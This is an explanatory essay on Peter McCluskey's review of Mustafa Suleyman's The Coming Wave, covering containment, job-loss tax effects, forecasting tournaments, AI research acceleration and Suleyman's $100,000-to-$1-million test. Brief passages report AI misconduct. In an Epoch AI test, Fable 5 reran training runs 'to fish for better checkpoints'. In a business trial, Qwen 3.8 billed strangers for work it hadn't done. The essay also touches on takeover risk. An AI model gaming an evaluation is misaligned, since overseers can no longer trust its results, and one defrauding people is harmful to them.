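# Peter McCluskey's review of Mustafa Suleyman's The Coming Wave

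## What does The Coming Wave argue, and what was McCluskey's verdict?

*The Coming Wave* is about how societies might keep control of artificial intelligence and synthetic biology (designing new organisms and redesigning existing ones). Mustafa Suleyman, an AI entrepreneur, wrote it with the British writer and publisher Michael Bhaskar, and it came out in early September 2023. The investor Peter McCluskey reviewed it on his blog, Bayesian Investor, on 28 September. He gave it four stars and told readers to feel free to stop partway through.

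Suleyman founded the AI company DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, aiming to reproduce human intelligence in software. Google later bought the company, and Suleyman spent a decade there before becoming a vice president at Google. He was running Inflection AI, a start-up he had co-founded, when the book appeared. In March 2024 Microsoft (2024) announced that he would lead a new division, Microsoft AI, to develop its Copilot assistant and other consumer products. GeekWire's *Microsoft revamps Copilot structure, elevating former Snap exec* reports that two years later the company narrowed his job to building its most advanced models and pursuing superintelligence. He was still chief executive of Microsoft AI in November 2026, when *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights* (Landymore, 2026) reported his views about rights for AI systems. Suleyman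 builds the technology his book warns about, and he admits in its first chapter that this biases him about how much the technology matters.

McCluskey had followed AI for a long time too. In a later review, Bayesian Investor's *If Anyone Builds It* (2025), he recalled writing his 1993 master's thesis on neural nets, the networks of adjustable numbers that underlie today's AI models, and correctly predicting that they would become the foundation of AI. He also wrote that assuming "nothing ever happens" had helped him make money in the stock market, though the exceptions had been painful. He already believed that AI would soon matter a great deal, so he mostly wanted to know whether Suleyman's book could persuade other people.

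### From the wave to the dilemma

In *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman and Bhaskar argue from history that almost every foundational technology gets cheaper and easier to use and then spreads, whatever its inventors intended. Thomas Edison meant the phonograph to preserve people's thoughts and help the blind, but to his horror, most buyers wanted music. The P2P Foundation's notes on the book list attempts to hold back technologies, including the printing press, the crossbow and, in 17th-century Japan under the Tokugawa shogunate, foreign technology. None of these attempts worked in the long run. Nuclear weapons come closest to an exception, but according to Wally Boston's chapter-by-chapter summary of the book, Suleyman thinks the problem remains unsolved because a hostile group could still build or obtain a bomb.

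The book defines a "wave" as the worldwide spread of a generation of technology built around a new general-purpose invention. Suleyman treats AI and synthetic biology as a single wave partly because nearly everything in the human world comes from either living things or human intelligence, and these technologies open both to engineering. The other reason is that they speed each other up. The book's best example is AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shape a protein folds into. Boston reports that it got 25 of 43 difficult proteins right at a 2018 contest, while the runner-up got three. DeepMind later published structures for some 200 million proteins. Over the same period the tools of biology became cheap, and a benchtop machine that prints DNA can cost as little as $25,000. Suleyman recalls a seminar at which a professor argued that one person today probably "has the capacity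 to kill a billion people". He doesn't name the professor or give a calculation, so the number is hard to assess, but it explains why falling prices worry him as much as scientific breakthroughs do.

Four features make this wave harder to contain than earlier ones:

- **Asymmetry** means that a small group can do harm that once took a large organisation. Suleyman's example is a swarm of drones against a conventional army.
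- **Hyper-evolution** is the pace that becomes possible when design moves out of physical materials and into software, where developers can test and discard versions quickly.
- **Omni-use** describes a technology with a very wide range of purposes. A nuclear weapon has one purpose, whereas a general AI system may help with drug design, fraud and homework, and a government that bans the system loses all of them.
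- **Autonomy** is a system's capacity to act without human direction. It weakens any safeguard that depends on a person approving each step.

In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, an excerpt on his website, Suleyman (2023) draws practical advice from these features. He would encourage narrow systems because they are easier to contain than general ones. He also favours defensive technologies over offensive ones, and thinks we are less likely to lose control of a technology designed to need human intervention.

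Suleyman thinks nobody can persuade the developers to stop, because too many people have reasons to continue. McCluskey's summary of those reasons differs from the book's text. He names three incentives: profit, nations' need to protect themselves from other nations, and competition for prestige. Suleyman and Bhaskar also name three in their opening chapter, but theirs are geopolitical competition, financial reward and an open, distributed culture of research. Their eighth chapter, "Unstoppable Incentives", has a longer list. ReadinGraphics' *Book Summary* lists five, adding global challenges and ego to the three from the opening chapter. SuperSummary lists six, counting the arms race separately from national pride and strategic necessity.

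Five seems the best count of the forces driving the technology, since the arms race is a form of geopolitical competition. McCluskey's "prestige" matches ego and may also cover part of the research culture, because he writes elsewhere in the review about academics who work for prestige. His list omits global challenges, which matters because Suleyman hopes AI will help with climate change, ageing populations and food. Stopping the technology would mean giving up that help, whereas the world would lose little it needed if greed, rivalry and vanity were the only drivers.

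The book's "dilemma" is that both letting these technologies spread and trying to control them could end badly. Suleyman argues that if they spread freely, someone will eventually cause a catastrophe, deliberately or by accident, such as an engineered pandemic or a cyberattack that AI makes far more powerful. He thinks each of these may be unlikely, but that even a slim chance calls for urgent action. If governments take fright, however, some will create a dystopia by watching everyone all the time to catch the one person with a dangerous design. Suleyman also rejects a ban, because he thinks states and companies will not give up such an advantage unilaterally, and that societies that stop developing technology tend to become unstable and collapse.

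The second of those grounds is weaker than the first, because it applies much more to a general halt to technology than to a narrow one. A country that paused one line of AI research while still improving its medicine and power grid would hardly be stagnant, and Suleyman himself wants to slow AI development for a time.

Suleyman recommends "the narrow path", a balance between openness and closure that avoids both catastrophe and oppressive control. In a passage the P2P Foundation reproduces, he accepts that limiting the spread of dangerous technology will mean "real censorship, possibly well beyond national borders", and admits he is not always sure where the right balance lies.

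### Containment and the ten steps

Suleyman calls staying on that path "containment". McCluskey wrote that he could "only guess" what the word meant, but the book defines it several times. The glossary at the front defines it as "the ability to monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". The third chapter, which the publisher reprinted in part as *FROM THE PAGE* (2025), extends this ability to any stage of a technology's development or deployment, and in some circumstances to preventing its spread. The opening chapter, though, describes containment as "an interlocking set of technical, social, and legal mechanisms". The word therefore covers both an ability society would have and the mechanisms that would provide it, which may be part of what confused McCluskey. Suleyman also warns against taking the word too literally. He means guardrails more than a sealed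 box, though he thinks rogue malware or a dangerous pathogen might need to be sealed off.

McCluskey read Suleyman as believing that wise governments are the only hope for containing the wave, and as having mostly given up on governments being that competent. Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025), in a review for a US military journal also titled *The Coming Wave*, came away with nearly the opposite impression, that Suleyman sees a stronger nation-state as the best hope. Suleyman's position in the excerpt on his website falls somewhere between these two readings. He calls regulation essential but insufficient, and says that governments tend to prepare for the last crisis, which he blames on the difficulty of new threats rather than any flaw in the idea of government. He concludes that no government, or group of governments, can contain the wave alone.

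Hence a plan with ten parts. The steps run outwards from computer code and DNA to international treaties and public opinion. Mitcham and Fuchs, in *AI's Wave*, a 2024 review, go through them in the book's order:

1. **Safety:** fund an "Apollo program" for AI safety and biosafety, on the model of the Moon landings.
2. **Audits:** check that safety measures work as their designers intended.
3. **Choke points:** use bottlenecks, such as the few firms that make advanced chips, to slow development and buy time.
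4. **Makers:** bring critics into the work of building the technology.
5. **Businesses:** create companies that tie profit to a social purpose.
6. **Governments:** have states build technology themselves, hire experts and set standards.
7. **Alliances:** negotiate treaties comparable to those on nuclear weapons.
8. **Culture:** get developers to share their failures openly and quickly.
9. **Movements:** build public pressure for containment.
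10. **Coherence:** make the other nine work together.

### Four stars, and permission to quit

McCluskey commented on only some of these steps, in what he called an arbitrary sample. Overall, he found Suleyman's advice "vaguely good" but probably too ordinary for the size of the problem, and he thought Suleyman was vague about what failure would look like. He gave the book four stars mainly because it was "a serious attempt by a reputable authority to convince laymen" that big changes were close.

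McCluskey expected the book to change the minds of "maybe 2%" of its readers, a guess not based on any survey. He thought a large fraction would come expecting hype and would not look closely enough to see why Suleyman was excited. He also saw "depressingly little" that the book's intended audience could do about AI, even if convinced.

One LessWrong copy of the review, *Book review*, ends more cheerfully than the blog version, with four extra sentences that mention Suleyman's podcast appearances and predict that the book's release will be "quite beneficial for us". These sentences are probably a reader's comment, so they aren't good evidence of McCluskey's view.

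McCluskey's four stars may seem generous for a book with inadequate advice that is unlikely to convert many readers, but he placed nearly all its value in the first third or first half. In the American paperback, the halfway point falls at about page 143, a few pages before the third part begins. A reader who stops there has read about the history, the technologies, the four features and the incentives. The ten steps don't begin until page 239, so McCluskey in effect recommended Suleyman's account of the problem and treated his solution as optional reading.

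This is consistent, because someone can be right that a danger is coming without having a good idea what to do about it, and the warning is still worth having if other people might think of something better. McCluskey's own reason was more modest. He assumed that people are better off understanding more, unless proven otherwise. His case depends heavily on that assumption, since he expected few readers to change their minds and thought those who did could do little afterwards. He did not consider who the 2% might be. The paperback carries praise from Al Gore, Bill Gates and the former British foreign secretary David Miliband. Their praise does not show that the book changed their minds, but it does show that the book reached people with far more influence than the average reader McCluskey had in mind. Persuading a few of them could matter more than persuading thousands of others.

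Other reviewers also found the remedies weak, but they disagreed about how much this mattered. Judging the book as a plan, Mitcham and Fuchs called the policy proposals its most "problematic" aspect and the whole "ultimately unsatisfying", although they thought it made a compelling case that containment is not possible. Khooshabeh and Underwood thought Suleyman relied too much on the nation-state where international cooperation was necessary, but they still recommended the book to military readers.

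McCluskey took the same approach two years later with a much darker book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. On Bayesian Investor, he called its first part essential reading for anyone not yet at least mildly worried about AI. But he spent much of the review doubting the policies Yudkowsky and Soares propose, including a ban on publishing some AI research. He thought regulators would struggle to define what to ban, and that for some advances the ban might delay progress by less than a year.

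## Where did McCluskey think Suleyman understated or overstated the dangers?

McCluskey thought Suleyman understated the largest danger and overstated at least one smaller one. On Bayesian Investor, he complained that Suleyman was mostly vague about what failure looks like. Suleyman warns of "an existential threat to nation-states", meaning an upheaval in the geopolitical order, and only much later of "an existential risk to the species". These are very different, since a state can collapse while nearly everyone in it survives. McCluskey also found the book's tone calmer than either line had led him to expect. He thought the confusion was summed up in the sentence where Suleyman concedes "compelling evidence that containment is not possible", then calls himself an optimist by temperament.

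The charge of vagueness is only partly fair. Suleyman describes engineered pandemics, AI-assisted cyberattacks and governments that watch everyone, which are all recognisable ways for things to go wrong. The charge is stronger when it comes to human extinction, because none of these obviously leads to it, and even the professor's billion deaths would leave most of humanity alive.

In *Uncontrollable* (2025), his review of Darren McKee's book of the same name, McCluskey later excused a similar gap. The book is about superintelligence, meaning AI powerful enough to destroy the world. McCluskey wrote that McKee "doesn't quite explain how misalignment implies extinction", misalignment being an AI system's pursuit of goals its developers never intended. He thought this omission was mostly appropriate, since the topic is tricky and few upcoming decisions depend on whether AI systems would treat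 us like pets or as humans treated Neanderthals. He still thought no other book came close to it as an introduction for newcomers. Perhaps he wanted *The Coming Wave* to state plainly how bad things could get, more than to describe how they would get there.

### Why was the book so calm?

McCluskey offered two explanations for the book's tone and guessed that both were partly true. Suleyman might have assumed that most readers wouldn't believe him if he sounded more frightened, or he might have been resigned to the human race taking a big gamble.

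In the week the book came out, Suleyman gave an interview to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, that supports something close to the idea that readers wouldn't believe him. He said he had framed the book around the stability of the nation-state because national security officials think in terms of hostile groups and threats to the state. By his account, they listened when he talked about people misusing AI to do harm, but policymakers had lost interest when the subject was superintelligence, which they thought was speculative and not their concern. He added that people who had barely heard of artificial general intelligence knew about "the paperclip thing", a thought experiment in which an AI system told to make paperclips destroys everything else to make more. The episode summary for *Can We Contain Artificial Intelligence?* (Harris, 2023) also lists superintelligence "as a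 distraction from more pressing problems" among the topics Harris and Suleyman had discussed a few days earlier.

Suleyman changed which topics he talked about more than he toned down his warnings. He did this partly with officials in mind, whereas McCluskey was judging the book as an appeal to laymen. At the end of the interview, the host, Rob Wiblin, asked whether misalignment wasn't still urgent. Suleyman apologised for seeming to trivialise it, said he had meant "the tactics of talking about these things publicly", and said the field needed ten times as many people. He sounded much more worried there than he had seemed to McCluskey in the book.

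Suleyman also showed some signs of resignation. Wiblin pointed out that Inflection was building one of the world's largest supercomputers and asked whether this might speed up the race. Suleyman replied that the incentives were so strong that staying out would not make the models any less likely, so he had better build them safely. But he said Inflection was not working on autonomy or recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving AI systems, so that each generation speeds up the next), and was not trying to build a superintelligence. Three years later, his job at Microsoft was to work on superintelligence.

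A simpler explanation, which McCluskey did not list, is that Suleyman thought the worst danger was some way off. In the interview, Suleyman agreed with Wiblin that misuse was the problem for the next couple of years and that models running out of control were a problem for ten years' time and beyond. He also rejected the idea that a model would escape, deceive people and acquire resources just because its developers made it larger, which he called anthropomorphism. This was a disagreement about the facts, so at least some of his calm was sincere.

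Suleyman's tone was calm, but he still took the danger seriously. He told 80,000 Hours that he gave "a nontrivial percentage" to some kind of existential threat within the decade, and that this was a serious risk in itself. McCluskey had a similar timetable, expecting AI to reach human levels in the early 2030s. The two men seem to have disagreed more about how forcefully to warn people than about when AI would become dangerous.

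### How has the ten-year estimate held up?

Suleyman said that by ten years he meant the medium term rather than exactly ten years, so what happens by any one year can't prove him wrong. But he said the danger would likely come sooner if developers designed models to act autonomously by default, choosing their own goals and tools, or if models updated their own code and retrained themselves.

When Wiblin asked what would hold back really useful autonomous agents for another ten years, Suleyman answered, "I don't think we'll have useful examples of that." If he meant this literally, he was wrong within about three years. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents, and says its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. But people still give these agents their tasks, and Suleyman worried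 most about systems that would set their own.

The evidence on self-improvement is harder to interpret. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether a model can make a discovery in AI research by itself. Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on specialised AI chips, without internet access, and told them to invent a training technique. For comparison, it used a recent method from human researchers, in which an AI system learns from its previous mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing that method.

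On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. But its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% after Owen and Bye adjusted for that and excluded gains from outside the task's scope. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models that had probably memorised the human paper still couldn't match its result, so the difficulty lies in carrying out ideas as well as in having them. Owen and Bye concluded that AI is "far from automating AI R&D", although progress has been exceptionally fast.

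A month later METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a more alarming result. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The speed-up estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the researchers analysed the benchmarks. It fell to 1.4 times when they included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the work.

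The two results are compatible. Epoch AI tested whether a model could do a research project alone, while METR estimated how much faster a company moves when people and AI work together. A company can double its pace while its staff still choose the direction and throw out false results. Recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI speeds up the next, could therefore begin well before AI can replace a researcher, which makes Epoch AI's finding less reassuring than it first looks. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", meaning progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research.

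Some experts now think Suleyman's ten years was far too long. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI from human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board, told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the chance of superintelligence within a year is about one in three if developers do not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year at closer to 10% than 1%. Others expect a longer wait. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040.

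Suleyman's ten-year forecast runs to 2033, which falls between these two views, and nothing so far refutes it. But both of his warning signs have begun to appear in the first third of that period, and by his reasoning that should make the date earlier.

### Would a jobs recession ruin public finances?

McCluskey's clearest example of overstatement is Suleyman's prediction that a jobs recession "will crater tax receipts" and so damage public services and welfare programmes just when people most need them. McCluskey called this a digression from Suleyman's areas of expertise. He replied that many governments had coped with a sudden jobs recession at the start of the COVID pandemic, at least for a year. He saw a good chance that capital gains on the shares of leading AI companies would make up for lost taxes on wages. And since a massive AI workforce would create plenty of wealth, he didn't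 see why governments would struggle to take enough of it to pay for more welfare.

US federal revenue gives some idea of how much that new wealth would have to supply. In fiscal year 2024, according to the Congressional Budget Office, about $49 of every $100 came from individual income tax, $35 from payroll taxes, $11 from corporate income tax and $5 from everything else. If three-quarters of individual income tax falls on wages, which is a rough guess, then taxes on wages supply about $72 of each $100, and taxes on profits, investments and other business income supply about $23.

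If total wages fell by 10% and the taxes on them fell in proportion, the government would lose about $7, and taxes on profits and investments would have to bring in 31% more to replace it. If wages fell by 30%, the government would lose nearly $22, and taxes on profits and investments would have to almost double. These figures don't include the cost of supporting people who lost their jobs.

McCluskey's offset is therefore plausible if job losses are modest, but harder to achieve if they are large. It also requires AI to create new wealth, not just move income from workers to shareholders. An extra dollar of ordinary wages usually brings the federal government about 15 cents in payroll taxes and 10 to 22 cents in income tax. An extra dollar of corporate profit brings in 21 cents, plus any tax shareholders later pay on dividends and on gains when they sell their shares.

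COVID is a less comforting precedent than McCluskey suggested. Federal revenue fell by only about 1% in fiscal year 2020, which supports him, but the deficit roughly tripled to $3.1 trillion. The government borrowed to cover it, and its lenders could expect most of the lost jobs to come back. If AI eliminated jobs permanently, lenders might be more cautious, unless AI also made the economy grow fast enough for the government to repay them.

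Share gains can also reverse. The PHLX index of chip companies lost roughly 35% of its value in 2022. If AI shares fell like that while jobs were disappearing, tax revenue from both wages and capital gains would shrink.

The argument is weakest for countries without large AI companies. If a call centre in Manila replaced its staff with an American model, some of the money it had paid in wages would go to a company that the Philippines has little power to tax. The government could still tax residents' spending and any profits that competition left local firms, but it would have no boom in AI shares to tax. Suleyman's "will" is too strong for the United States, and would have been easier to defend if he had been writing about poorer countries that sell office work abroad.

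### Synthetic biology and the charge of alarmism

McCluskey barely assessed synthetic biology, although it is one of the two main technologies in Suleyman's wave. He described the middle of the book as a survey of other technologies that might arrive soon, and gave no opinion on engineered pandemics. The omission is odd because he complained about vagueness, and a pandemic is one of the most concrete failures Suleyman describes.

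Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that AI "clearly lowers the barrier to entry" for making a dangerous compound or pathogen, because a model can coach someone through the work, including where to get tools and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. He wanted the law to prevent such coaching. But he thought developers could remove much of the dangerous content from their models, and that determined people could already find the knowledge online. He did not think Llama 2, whose weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) Meta had released for anyone to copy, had materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

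Hong and colleagues (2026) later tested such coaching in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. Suleyman had called the coaching effect "for sure true" two years before those models existed, so he was probably too confident, at least about beginners. The trial did not test trained biologists or the stronger models of late 2026.

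Captain Brad Worley of the US Air Force, reviewing the book for Air University, thought it overstated the threat from both AI and synthetic biology. He found it "overly alarmist", with too much about worst cases such as surveillance states and all-powerful corporations, and too little about the benefits or the chance that societies would adapt step by step. He also complained that it lacked detailed discussion of synthetic biology. But Worley offered little evidence that the threat was small. He mainly argued that the book lacked balance and that the future is hard to predict, and an unpredictable future could also turn out worse than Suleyman feared. The trial partly supports his view on biology, but METR's findings make his doubts about AI look weaker than they did when he wrote.

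McCluskey and Worley came away from the same book with opposite impressions of its tone, probably because they brought such different expectations to it. In his January 2025 review of *Uncontrollable*, McCluskey lowered his estimate of the chance of human extinction this century from 15% to 12%. He also raised his estimate of a "safe but disappointing future" to 10%, without giving the earlier figure. He seems to have meant one in which AI systems keep people from harm but leave them with mediocre lives, perhaps by diverting most of the world's resources from things like beer and skiing to curing cancer and depression. Together, the estimates give a 22% chance of a future he would regret. Someone with that outlook could easily find a book too calm even if it worried an Air Force captain.

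## How could a reader tell Suleyman's warning from ordinary hype?

McCluskey wrote on Bayesian Investor that an average person would struggle to tell Suleyman's warnings from the usual hype about new technologies, and that he didn't know what Suleyman could have done better. Most claims that a technology is about to change everything are wrong, so a sensible reader discounts all of them, including the few that are true.

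Suppose, for illustration, that one in 100 claims like Suleyman's is true, and that equally confident, well-qualified people make the false ones. A speaker's confidence and qualifications then don't raise the chance that a claim is true above 1%. If a warning as good as Suleyman's were ten times as likely to accompany a true claim as a false one, the chance would rise to about 9%. A reader could reasonably stay sceptical at 9% but would have good reason to look further, which McCluskey expected few to do.

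McCluskey himself made the mistake of not looking carefully at how COVID was spreading in February 2020, when he was tired of reading about possible pandemics of SARS, Ebola and swine flu. In his 2025 review on Bayesian Investor, he blamed a century of pandemics that had harmed the United States less than alarmists had led people to expect. He thought an offer to bet might have got his attention, although he could consider only a limited number of offers. He found it hard to decide what to bet on with AI.

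The comparison with COVID shows that a warning people have learned to ignore can be true, but not that Suleyman's is. McCluskey had been right to worry less about the earlier outbreaks. People also learned within weeks that the COVID warnings were right, whereas someone who ignores Suleyman may not find out for years whether that was a mistake.

### The forecasters who wouldn't budge

McCluskey had already tried to persuade other forecasters in 2022, when he entered the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament as a superforecaster, someone with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*. Participants forecast and debated in four stages, with rewards for persuading each other. The superforecasters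 put the risk of human extinction from AI at 0.38%, and the experts put it at 3%.

McCluskey argued that AI would transform the world in a decade or so, and mostly failed to convince the other superforecasters. He thought his claims were so unusual that people demanded more proof than he could give in a few hours. More time might not have helped, though, as *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023) reported "minimal convergence" after months of debate and millions of words. A follow-up by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2023 brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned. The sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at roughly 0.12%, the concerned group put it at roughly 20%, and neither side moved much.

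Outcomes are now known for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to the AI results that actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
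| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, the experts' was $3.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters were also closer on how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. Their scepticism therefore made them more accurate than the experts about green technology but less accurate about AI, as we would expect from McCluskey's account of hype.

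These results don't show that he was right about the larger question. The institute found no significant link between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risk, so people who predicted the maths results were not more credible about extinction.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules. One was to predict that nothing would change, which is close to McCluskey's starting point in the stock market. The other was to predict that current trends would continue, and even the participants' combined forecasts did not beat it.

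### A graph of generality

McCluskey's remedy was also to extend a trend. He wished Suleyman had shown a graph of how AI's generality, the range of tasks one system can do, was accelerating. He would have drawn it to imply that AI would reach human levels in the early 2030s. A decade earlier, he wrote, it was hard to see how a program designed to play Go could look better than "a total idiot" at chess. By 2023 developers were working to suppress abilities they didn't want. He guessed that about a third of the human effort in training GPT-4 went into suppressing them.

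McCluskey admitted that his numbers would be "somewhat arbitrary and hard to defend in detail". Two months before the review, he had estimated that the most general AI had overtaken under 1% of human cognition a decade earlier and about 10% by 2022. If that share grows tenfold every decade, it reaches 100% in about 2032. He didn't publish this calculation, but it fits his date well. The result depends heavily on his two guesses and on how the share grows. If the true figures were 1% and 5%, the same method gives about 2041. If the share grows in a straight line from 1% to 10% and beyond, it doesn't reach 100% until the 2120s.

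Generality is hard to measure because there is no agreed list of human tasks to count. Writing a sonnet and writing a limerick could count as one task or two, and a test with many coding problems will favour a model that is good at code. Developers can also train models for whatever the test contains. McCluskey found that much of the disagreement in the tournament was about whether better scores reflected broader intelligence or practice at narrow tasks.

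The Epoch Capabilities Index is probably the closest thing to his graph. Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on any benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as its general capability increases, and that benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how steep their curves are. It compares many models on overlapping sets of benchmarks to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability together. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the other main measure, METR's time horizon.

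METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it is predicted to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The horizon describes how difficult the work is, not how long the model can run. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026, METR could no longer measure the best models precisely. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, too few to measure Claude Mythos Preview's horizon precisely.

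METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Developers can train a model intensively on code and maths because a computer can check the answers, but it is much harder to train one this way to choose a research question.

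Statisticians have found problems with the time horizon too. Fithian (2026) showed in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as those taking 30, so going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3 but would barely change the doubling time. If horizons double every four months, as Newsroom America reports, an error that size moves a forecast by only about five months. This supports McCluskey's view that the details are arbitrary but the pattern is "hard to deny".

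The larger difficulty is that neither graph marks human level. A reader can't infer from an index score of 170 or a horizon of 100 hours whether AI can do most people's jobs. METR (2026) found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software. At the same doubling rate, computer use would lag software by about two years, but judgement may not improve at that rate. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that neither of the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index met the standard it expects of its own employees. The graphs are good evidence that AI isn't ordinary hype, but weaker evidence for any particular date.

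McCluskey discussed such graphs again in September 2025. He wrote that many trend lines suggested AI would surpass humans in the early 2030s, the same date he had given two years earlier. But he had become more doubtful that the graphs would persuade people, noting that others had tried the approach "with unclear results". He thought the easiest evidence to understand was that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for helping to create modern AI, worried that his life's work was a mistake.

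### The Modern Turing Test as a bet

McCluskey's other advice was to look for forecasts with clear dates and take them more seriously than vague ones. A date lets other people show that a forecast was wrong, though it doesn't make the forecast more accurate. It also partly solves McCluskey's problem of what to bet on.

The forecast that interested McCluskey most was Suleyman's "Modern Turing Test". Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation. Suleyman's test is whether an AI can turn $100,000 into $1 million on Amazon in a few months. He expected an AI to succeed within a year with a few minor human interventions, and "probably fully autonomously within three to five years", so the deadlines are 2024 with help and 2026 to 2028 without it. He was more cautious when the book came out, telling 80,000 Hours that success was "plausible" in two years with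 minor human oversight. People would register the company and manage the bank account, while the AI would invent a product, negotiate with manufacturers and find a firm to ship the goods.

To earn a tenfold return in three months, the business would have to grow by about 115% a month. Over six months, it would have to grow by about 47% a month. Few human entrepreneurs could do this, so an AI could run a shop well and still fail.

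An AI could also pass the test by luck. If it staked everything on a fair gamble with a tenfold payout, it would succeed 10% of the time. Someone who ran 20 copies would have an 88% chance of at least one success to advertise. Anyone betting on the test would therefore need to agree on how many attempts count and rule out gambling. They would also need to settle whether $1 million means sales or profit, whether to include the cost of running the AI, and which human interventions are minor.

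The 2024 deadline seems to have passed without a public success, and recent attempts at full autonomy have gone badly. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each started five real online businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000, a bank account and no human help from 30 November 2026. Together, the businesses made 12 sales and lost $2,742. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89 per business and no sales.

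Growth of 115% a month would have earned each business about $86 in that time. This is a harsh comparison, because new businesses often lose money at first and 77 hours is only a small part of three months. Andon Labs also banned unsolicited messages to potential customers. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an earlier trial without that rule, in which seven models each received $300 and had 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing, though one of them, Qwen 3.8, billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done. If those people had paid, the money would have come from fraud, so a bet should exclude that too. Together, the models also used about $2,800 of computing, more than the $2,100 they had started with.

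A shop in San Francisco comes closer to Suleyman's terms. According to *World's first AI store manager*, an agent called Luna received $100,000, signed a lease, haggled with suppliers and hired staff. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes a shop with no customers that was losing money fast. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) was more favourable about an AI-run café in Stockholm, but the café had been open for only two weeks, and a busy opening doesn't guarantee a profit.

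AI does much better in simulated businesses. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra finished a simulated year of running a vending machine with an average of $15,515. Real customers are harder to win, and their feedback on a model's mistakes comes slowly. Suleyman still has until 2028, but a tenfold return would require an enormous improvement on these results. He was too optimistic about business, even though AI exceeded the forecasters' expectations in maths over the same years.

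McCluskey's second choice was Suleyman's forecast of robots with human dexterity that take instructions in plain English and cost as much as a microwave. Suleyman called this "utterly inevitable over a twenty-year horizon", or by 2043. Understanding English is probably the easiest part. In January 2026 METR put the time horizon of Claude 4.5 Sonnet for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Robots have plenty of time to improve, but "inevitable" is too strong for a forecast that also depends on the price of motors and hands.

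### Does the money show that AI is different?

McCluskey also compared AI with nanotechnology, the building of machines from individual molecules, which had attracted dramatic predictions earlier. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler forecast that nanotechnology would become important in 15 to 30 years. McCluskey thought Suleyman's forecasts were somewhat more dramatic than Drexler's. He was most struck by how differently investors had reacted.

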